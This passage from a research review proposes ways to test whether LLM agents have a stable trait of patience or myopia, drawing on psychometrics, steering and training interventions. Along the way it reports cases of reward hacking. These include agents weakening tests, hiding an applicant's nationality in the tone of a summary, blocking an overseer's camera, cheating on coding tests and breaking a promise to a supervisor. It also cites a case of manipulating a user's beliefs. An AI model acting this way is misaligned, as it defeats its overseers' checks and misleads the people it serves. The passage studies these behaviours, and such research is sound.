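Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for tendencies that carry over from one type of task to another. They collected records of 80 models working on 12 types of task and measured 318 features of what the agents did and wrote. After adjusting for the task and the agent software, they found 179 features that were stable within a task type. Of those, 118 also ranked models similarly across task types, with an average correlation of at least .3. At a correlation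 of .3, a model in the top half on one type of task has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on another. Only 79 features also differed enough between models to be useful.

This is good evidence that some habits come from the model and not just the task, although the threshold was low. Planfulness, one of the six factors Zhao and colleagues found, sounds like the opposite of short-sightedness. It correlated .38 with success but was also higher in newer models (.42), so some of that link may reflect general progress.

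A planful agent, in this sense, states its next step at almost every turn and often returns to planning. That is different from foreseeing consequences or valuing later rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful models, yet its choices between sooner and later money mostly depended on the order in which the options were listed.

### What counts as a subject

Researchers can recruit thousands of unrelated people for a study, but there are far fewer language models, and many are closely related. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so five of them don't provide five independent pieces of evidence.

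If each family has m models, and models in the same family correlate at a on one test and b on the other, the variance of the estimated correlation between two unrelated tests is about 1 + (m − 1)ab times what it would be with unrelated models. With 25 models in five families of five, and a and b both equal to 0.7, the factor is 2.96, so the 25 models provide about as much information as eight unrelated ones.

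Desai and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals. Contreras repeated the factor analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. The results mostly held, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, could also be used as test subjects, but many abilities improve together over training. Suppose a model's share of patient answers rises from 50% to 90% as it learns to understand the questions, while its planning score rises from 20% to 70%. Over 50 checkpoints, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly even if no common trait linked them. Checkpoints from many separate training runs, compared at the same level of ability, would be more informative.

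Researchers can also create any number of subjects by telling one model to play different characters. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) had GPT-4 play 310 characters who rated themselves on about 1,700 adjectives. The results partly resembled the personality factors found in people. But in the six-factor version, only three factors grouped adjectives that consistently went together, and results varied when other models played the characters. Factor loadings were also higher than in the original human study, reaching .91 compared with .66. The factors may reflect how GPT-4 portrays people more than they reflect its own tendencies.

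Role-play may also explain part of the agreement between two tests of loss aversion in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026). Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. One test offered gambles with an even chance of winning some amount or losing $100. The other measured whether an investor sold winning shares sooner than losing ones. Across four models playing six kinds of investor, the correlation between the two tests was .42.

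One of the six investors was told that losses are particularly painful, which should raise both scores. If the other five behaved alike and the two scores were unrelated within each role, the effect sizes that Yee and Koh report would produce a correlation of roughly .17 from that instruction alone. Differences between the four models could add to it. Yee and Koh also conclude that the share-selling measure was unstable, so the correlation of .42 is weak evidence of a trait in the models themselves.

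Assigning a model different characters is a reasonable way to test whether it carries out assigned preferences consistently. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) assigned 24 sets of priorities about a player's own payoff, other players, equality and the environment. They estimated preferences from 15 standard instruments and from three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the instruments did not consistently predict choices in the games, but a statistical model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

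That statistical model has separate parameters for discounting later rewards and for looking only one step ahead, which a test of myopia must distinguish. But an agent that gives later rewards no weight chooses exactly like one that never considers them, so the two can't be told apart in that extreme case. The study also did not test patience, so it gives only indirect support for the idea that results from games agree better with results from other games than with results from isolated choices.

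### The nearest existing study

Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) came closest to giving the same models several tests of short-sightedness. The study started from a theory in criminology that people with low self-control prefer immediate gratification and so take illegitimate shortcuts. Seven models answered Kirby's money questionnaire, said whether they would take shortcuts in workplace dilemmas, and worked on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the coding tests contradicted the specification.

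The models' median discount rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006 per day, a twentyfold spread. This makes the questionnaire look more promising for ranking models than it did when three of four models got the same score. But a follow-up message telling a model that it was under pressure raised its rate almost 13-fold on average, so a model's score may depend nearly as much on the conversation as on the model.

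What models said about shortcuts in the dilemmas did not predict how often they cheated on the coding tasks. The rank correlation was .30 across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, and .08 after two more models brought the total to 21. One reason may be that most models answered the dilemmas in nearly the same way. Four of the seven never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, and a fifth did so twice. Two of those four never cheated on the coding tasks either, but the other two cheated 86% and 69% of the time.

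The money questionnaire doesn't seem to match the cheating results much better. Pressure in a fresh conversation made four models noticeably less patient, and three of those four cheated. It had no clear effect on the other three, and two of those cheated. Seven models are far too few to rule out a relationship, but the results show no sign of a strong one.

It is also doubtful that the cheating was short-sighted. The agents were told that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed, and they faced no later loss for cheating. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction to follow the specification and leave the contradictory test failing, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts. Many of the agents may have been choosing between conflicting instructions, which has little to do with how they value the future.

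### A study that could test for a single trait

A better study would fill in Campbell and Fiske's table with tests designed for language models:

| | Patience | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How long the model intends to wait in the game below | How far it intends to inflate the balloons below |
| Choices | A smaller reward now or a larger one later | A certain reward or a gamble |
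| Game | Harvesting alone from a stock that grows | Inflating balloons that may burst |

Each model should answer the questionnaires and play the games in separate conversations. The choices should use new amounts, vary the delay separately from the size of the premium, and list each option first half of the time. Before calculating a discount rate, researchers should check that a longer delay makes the model less willing to wait, since Tak and colleagues did not find this pattern in most of their models.

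The harvesting game needs several growth rates to separate patient models from very patient ones. If the stock grows by 5% a round, an agent should leave it alone only if its discount factor is above 1/1.05, or about 0.95 per round. At 50% growth, the threshold is 0.67. Using several rates should spread out the scores better than the marshmallow game that Manakina and colleagues used. The agent should receive its harvest each round and play some practice rounds first.

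The balloon game pays more for each extra pump, but the agent loses that balloon's earnings if the balloon bursts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes a version in which the model states in advance how many pumps it wants. That makes the game another choice question, so this study should have the agent decide pump by pump.

A fourth measure of patience would let researchers check the one-factor model's products. It could be the share of cash that an agent invests in the first month of a simulated shop, with the returns stated plainly. They would also need two measures of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, to limit the error that a single noisy measure would leave.

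A study could realistically include 60 models, two from each of 30 families. Desai and colleagues included 53 models from 31 families. If models from the same family correlate at 0.7 on each test, the 60 models would provide about as much information as 40 unrelated ones, giving an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43. To reach 30 families, researchers would probably have to include some weak models, which would widen the range of ability and make adjusting for ability more important.

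Each test should have at least four wordings and two system prompts, with 20 runs of each combination. Researchers should calculate reliability between wordings, not between identical runs, and lengthen any test whose reliability is below 0.8. Repeating the short tests would cost little, since Ozer and Nti ran 600 coding episodes for $14.23. The simulated shop would be much more expensive, so it might have fewer runs.

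Before collecting the main data, the researchers should publish their predictions. If there is a single trait of patience, the four patience measures should have an average correlation of at least 0.4 with ability held fixed. They should agree with each other better than they agree with risk tests in the same format, and the three products should be equal within the margin of error. Other results would count against a single trait:

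| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tests are reliable, but the 95% interval for their average correlation lies entirely below 0.3 | They share little or nothing |
| Patience and risk tests in the same format agree better than patience tests in different formats | The scores mostly reflect the format |
| The patience tests agree until ability is held fixed | The scores mostly reflect ability |
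| Questionnaires agree with choices, and the game agrees with the shop, but the two pairs disagree | There are at least two traits |
| The models' ranking changes with the system prompt | The models have no stable level of patience to measure |

The researchers should also run a second version of the harvesting game in which the agent has to discover the growth rate. If scores on this version correlate with general ability while scores on the original correlate with the money choices, then the new version mainly tests foresight and the original is the better measure of time preference.

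## Changing an agent's horizon and seeing which tests respond

A correlation between two tests doesn't show what caused it, but an experiment can help identify the cause. If researchers make an agent more patient and it then does better on money choices, the harvesting game and the simulated shop, while its mathematics scores and risk-taking stay the same, the three tests of patience probably measure something in common.

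The one-factor model also predicts how far each score should move. If an intervention raises the trait by one standard deviation, the score on a test with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.8 standard deviations, and the score on a test with a loading of 0.4 should rise by 0.4. If the second score doesn't change, its correlation with the first probably came from something other than the trait.

The basic design is to train an agent on one test and measure it on the others. Suppose training an agent to choose later money also raises the share of rounds in which it leaves the stock alone in the harvesting game from 40% to 60%. The agent may have become more patient, but almost any extra training could change how it plays. A control copy should therefore train on the same money questions with answers that follow an irrelevant rule, such as picking the even amount. If the control copy leaves the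 stock alone in 55% of rounds, only 5 of the 20 points are evidence of patience. Another copy, trained to choose the earlier money, should leave the stock alone less often.

A game score that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The two tests may measure different traits, or the training may only have taught the agent to say "later" when someone mentions money. It also helps to run the experiment in reverse, training in the game and testing on money choices. Researchers can also start with agents whose horizon they set through the training objective, without training them on any of the tests.

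### Agents trained one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents like this to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers would not want. Some hacks need two steps, one to weaken a check and another to profit from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive for the first step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

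reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose an agent can give up 2 points now to service a machine or to disable its safety sensor. Either would bring in 5 points at the next step, but the overseer sees merit only in the servicing:

| Action | Ordinary training | Present reward only | MONA |
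|---|---|---|---|
| Service the machine | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| Disable the sensor | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

If doing nothing is worth 0, ordinary training encourages both actions, training on present reward alone encourages neither, and MONA encourages only the servicing.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. The MONA version earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

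In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. This let it score higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA version scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality, and changing it made little difference.

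These two environments are useful for validating tests of patience because the researchers gave both versions of the model the same rewards. They used the first step's reward as the overseer's approval, so the versions differed only in whether training also credited that step with later rewards.

The third environment allows a wider range of horizons. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. The point for the second box makes up for the penalty on up to 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at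 some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

Researchers could train language agents at several horizons in this way and see which proxy scores rise with the horizon. No one appears to have given such agents a money questionnaire or a harvesting game. Training on two-step coding problems might well leave money choices unchanged, so a fair trial would need more varied tasks and longer episodes.

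A MONA agent could also produce misleading test results. In the example above, it services the machine, which looks patient, although its training never credited it with the later 5 points. It would probably score highly in a simulated shop if its overseers had approved of investment. To learn whether it values later reward for its own sake, a tester would have to offer a gain that those overseers would not have recognised.

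MONA also fails to prevent two-step hacks if information about outcomes leaks into the approval. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the score for that decision was used as the approval. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary.

Changing the horizon can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with patience. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an assistant that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user rates the first attempt at −100 but, once his mind has changed, rates each further attempt at +100. An assistant that maximises his ratings over more than two steps will therefore influence him. Carroll and colleagues also find that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people. A test of manipulation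 might therefore respond to the horizon, which would make it a poor choice of unrelated test.

### Checking that the horizon really changed

Before interpreting the other scores, researchers need a simple check that the intervention worked. Krueger and colleagues built two such checks, which they call unit tests. One is the prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own last move. The other is a prediction problem in which the learner guesses two random numbers, each zero on average. Guessing zero for both is best for the current round, but if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

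With squared error as the penalty, guessing 0.5 for the second number raises the average loss by 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by σ² in the next, where σ² is the usual variance of the first number. If σ² is 1, a learner that counts the next round's loss should guess 0.5, and a myopic one should not.

Learners given ordinary training passed both tests, meaning they stayed myopic. Those given population-based training, which copies the best learners over the worst, often failed, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent. Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes. The copying step might evaluate learners over a longer span than their own training does. It might also favour learners that cooperate now simply because they probably cooperated last time too, and so have a better reward when evaluated.

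To separate the causes, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer training loop that maximised total reward over a fixed number of steps. Cooperation appeared only when the loop covered more than one step, so a longer span can be enough to produce it. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every step, which a longer span can't explain. Cooperation also appeared in the Q-learning runs, which had no outer loop, so correlation between successive moves can be enough too.

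They also tested context swapping, a remedy that would make a good control intervention. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner gets the benefit of any sacrifice. The reward function and learning algorithm stay the same. Swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten learners and copying after every step.

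Researchers could train some language agents to run the same simulated shop from month to month and move others to a new shop each month. Agents that keep their shops should learn to invest in them, while those that move should learn not to. If the two groups also differed on money choices and the harvesting game, that would be good evidence that the tests measure something in common.

However, context swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation, where a program recommended news articles and its choices changed what users liked. An intervention that succeeds on a unit test may not work on more complex tasks, so researchers should also test it in the setting they care about.

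### A check that a myopic model can pass

Designing such a check for a language model is difficult, as a 2022 experiment illustrates. Two researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to choose at random between answers labelled A and B. One answer was friendly and the other was offensive and false. They recorded only the probability the model gave each letter. Because the letters themselves are harmless, the researchers reasoned that a model avoiding the offensive answer's letter must be anticipating the words that would follow it.

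The experiment used over 1,000 prompts. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to give answers people approve of, leaned noticeably towards the friendly answer. The same three models were close to 50–50 when both answers were friendly or both were offensive.

The researchers then realised that a myopic model could produce the same result. The prompt already contained the offensive words next to their letter, so a model could have learned to avoid any letter beside such text without considering what it would write next.

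A reader raised a broader objection. If a prompt says that an assistant is never offensive, a model that only predicts the next token well will also avoid the offensive answer's letter, because that letter is an unlikely continuation. If that behaviour is myopic, the reader argued, it's hard to see why it should count as far-sighted when it comes from training. The researchers replied that it matters whether training scored single tokens or whole answers, but agreed that looking inside the model would be a better test.

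Another reader's objection is mathematical. In next-token training, the loss on a two-token text is

−log p(first token) − log p(second token | first token)

The model minimises the expected total loss by giving each token its true probability in context, which also minimises the expected loss on the first token alone. A perfect predictor that optimises for only the first token therefore behaves like one that optimises for both, so no test could distinguish them.

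The researchers planned a follow-up comparing prompts where the letter alone was a natural answer with prompts that required the model to repeat the whole answer. A far-sighted model should avoid the offensive letter more strongly in the second case. They also suggested looking for a rare word that leads to very predictable text. Suppose that, in the training data, one use of "this" in 10,000 is followed by a strange symbol and then a long run of the letter a. A model that produced the symbol after "this" much more than 0.01% of the time would be giving up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Finding such cases would mean searching an enormous amount of training text.

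### Steering a model towards later rewards

Researchers can also change a model without retraining it, by steering its internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. To build a steering direction, researchers usually average those numbers over examples of one behaviour and subtract the average for the opposite behaviour. They then add a multiple of the difference to the model's numbers while it works on something else.

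*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* applied this method to the myopic reward questions in 2023, using the difference between the model's activations on short-sighted and patient answers as the steering direction. This was an early sign that researchers could shift the answers by changing the model's activations. But a direction built from one set of questions and tested on similar ones may capture little more than how the model answers such questions. A test of short-sightedness itself would add the same direction while the model plays a waiting game.

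*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* looked for the preference more systematically, in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. One method trained simple classifiers to read the preference from each layer's activity, and they were most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%. Other methods estimated or measured how much each part of the model affected the choice, in some cases by copying activity from a run with one time horizon into a run with another. The four methods aimed at the preference all pointed to layers 17 to 35, and the attention component of layer 24 was particularly important.

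The model appears to make its decision between the end of the user's message and the start of its answer. Activity for long-term and short-term choices still overlapped heavily when the message ended, but had separated cleanly a few tokens later, just before the answer began.

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers below the one where the preference was easiest to read. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, it multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4. A model that started at 50–50 would then choose the long-term option about 77% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction made the short-term option more likely. Steering also shifted free text between dealing with immediate problems and longer-term strategy. At a strength of 60, text quality deteriorated.

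This is evidence of a cause inside the model, which a questionnaire score can't provide. But it comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the paper calls the steering results suggestive. Finding time preference in a region of the model also doesn't mean that the region is devoted to it. The same region encodes the reliability of a chain of reasoning, an unrelated property that classifiers could read with about 95% accuracy across layers 19 to 31. The direction for reliability was at right angles to the one for time preference, so steering one need not affect the other.

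The deadline test could help show what the push changes. If the push makes the model more patient, the model should choose the $100,000 in ten years more often when there is no deadline. If the model also chooses that option more often when the deadline is two years away, the push has made it favour distant options even when they are useless.

### Separate levers for words and actions

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) tested whether a single internal change, made by steering, affects both what a model says about risk and what it does. It used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and gave them two questionnaires, a card-turning game and a balloon-inflating game.

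The researchers built steering directions from several sources. As a control, they also pushed each model in random directions of the same strength. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations away from the average effect of the random pushes. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed that threshold:

| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
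|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of risk-takers or broad personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Pushing a model towards the description of a thrill-seeker made it call itself a risk-taker but did not make it take more risks, even when the push was stronger. Pushing it along directions derived from its own choices had a large effect on its behaviour but little effect on its self-report.

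Instructions seemed to affect both, but partly through their wording. For example, an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible contains a cue to choose large numbers. Removing such cues from the instruction-based direction left 32% of its effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for directions based on the model's own choices.

The researchers could make a model report more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the reverse, by combining a direction for behaviour with an opposing one for self-report. This worked in about 77% of attempts. A rise in self-reported patience after training would therefore be weak evidence that an agent had become more patient.

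A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If a general attitude to risk had driven choices in both games, much more of the effect should have carried over. These are small models making single decisions, so larger agents working over many steps may behave differently.

Researchers could repeat the study for patience with steering directions from three sources: instructions to wait, descriptions of patient people, and the model's own choices in the harvesting game. They would apply each direction, and random directions for comparison, while the model answered a questionnaire, chose between sums of money, played the game and did some mathematics. If patience is one trait, at least one direction should change the model's responses on the first three tasks but not its mathematics performance.

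They would need to watch for misleading cues here too, because choosing to wait usually means choosing the larger number. Adding payments the model has to make would help. A patient agent would rather pay $100 now than $110 in a month:

| Effect of the push | Receive $100 now or $110 in a month | Pay $100 now or $110 in a month |
|---|---|---|
| More patience | Later | Now |
| More attraction to large numbers | Later | Later |
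| More attraction to the word "month" | Later | Later |

Only greater patience moves the two answers in opposite directions.

Training may make a model's self-descriptions match its behaviour better than steering does. The risk study cites earlier work in which fine-tuning models on risky choices led them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The patience experiment is therefore worth running with both methods.

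### Opposite beliefs about what earns reward

A model may also look patient because it thinks patience will earn a good score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, developed a way to detect this behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

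Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise that it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the claim were true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

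Changing one belief is not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

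gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the developer prefers it

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the developer has a negative one.

They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish the work without it. The two copies learned either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

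| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the model did before fine-tuning, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. In a before-and-after comparison, this drop would have looked like an effect of the belief. Comparing the two copies with each other largely cancels it out.

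For coding style, the researchers measured each gap as a difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. On this scale, the gaps in the table would be about 0.75 and 4.2. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and European law, served as the control intervention. They changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

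The researchers also tested the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority. These were three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations, it was less successful with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, an explanation that is plausible but also favours their method.

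In another check, training in reward hacking raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. According to the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), these results fit Redwood Research's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack. There is no comparable set of models with known dispositions for checking tests of patience.

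The same approach could check a patience score. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward early investment while users prefer to keep cash, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy invests 30% of its cash in the simulated shop's first month and the second invests 8%, the shop test mostly measures the model's beliefs about what graders reward.

### Beliefs about when the reward arrives

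Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions, and time preference is a natural candidate. Suppose one copy of a model learns that graders give 10 points immediately for code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and 10 points a month later for code that uses ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The two copies should use comprehensions equally often if the model wants the points but doesn't mind waiting, whereas if it is impatient, each copy should use whichever style earns the points sooner.

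Varying the size of the later reward would then give a discount rate. If the difference between the copies disappears when the later reward is 15 points, the model values a reward in a month at 10/15, or about 67%, of an immediate one. Unlike a question about money, this test would use a reward that has at least affected the model's training.

The test works only for models whose choices depend on what the grader rewards. A model that ignores the grader would show no difference between the copies, however short-sighted it was. Researchers should therefore measure reward-seeking first, with both rewards arriving at once, and interpret the effect of timing only if the model chooses what the grader rewards.

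It is also unclear how a month's delay would affect a model. In training, it may matter less when a score arrives than whether it counts towards the current episode. A second pair of copies could test this. One would learn that problems in later sessions lower the score for today's work, and the other that each session is scored separately. If the copy with separate scores takes shortcuts that the other avoids, the model probably disregards what happens after its episode.

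Forecasting would suit this experiment because its questions have right answers. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* considers a model that cares only about doing well in ways that someone can verify soon after it answers. Such a model may not give its best answer to a question that resolves much later. The paper proposes having the model predict its own prediction at the next time step, rewarding it according to that later prediction, and using the real outcome only at the last step.

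Before trying the remedy, researchers could teach two copies of an agent different things about how three-month forecasts are scored. The first copy would learn that graders wait for the outcome, and the second that graders immediately judge how convincing the reasoning looks. If the first copy's forecasts were more accurate, the second could have forecast better than it did. That would suggest a short horizon, or at least a preference for pleasing the grader, rather than poor foresight. To distinguish a short horizon from a preference for pleasing the grader, researchers could teach a third copy that graders judge how convincing the reasoning looks, but only after three months.
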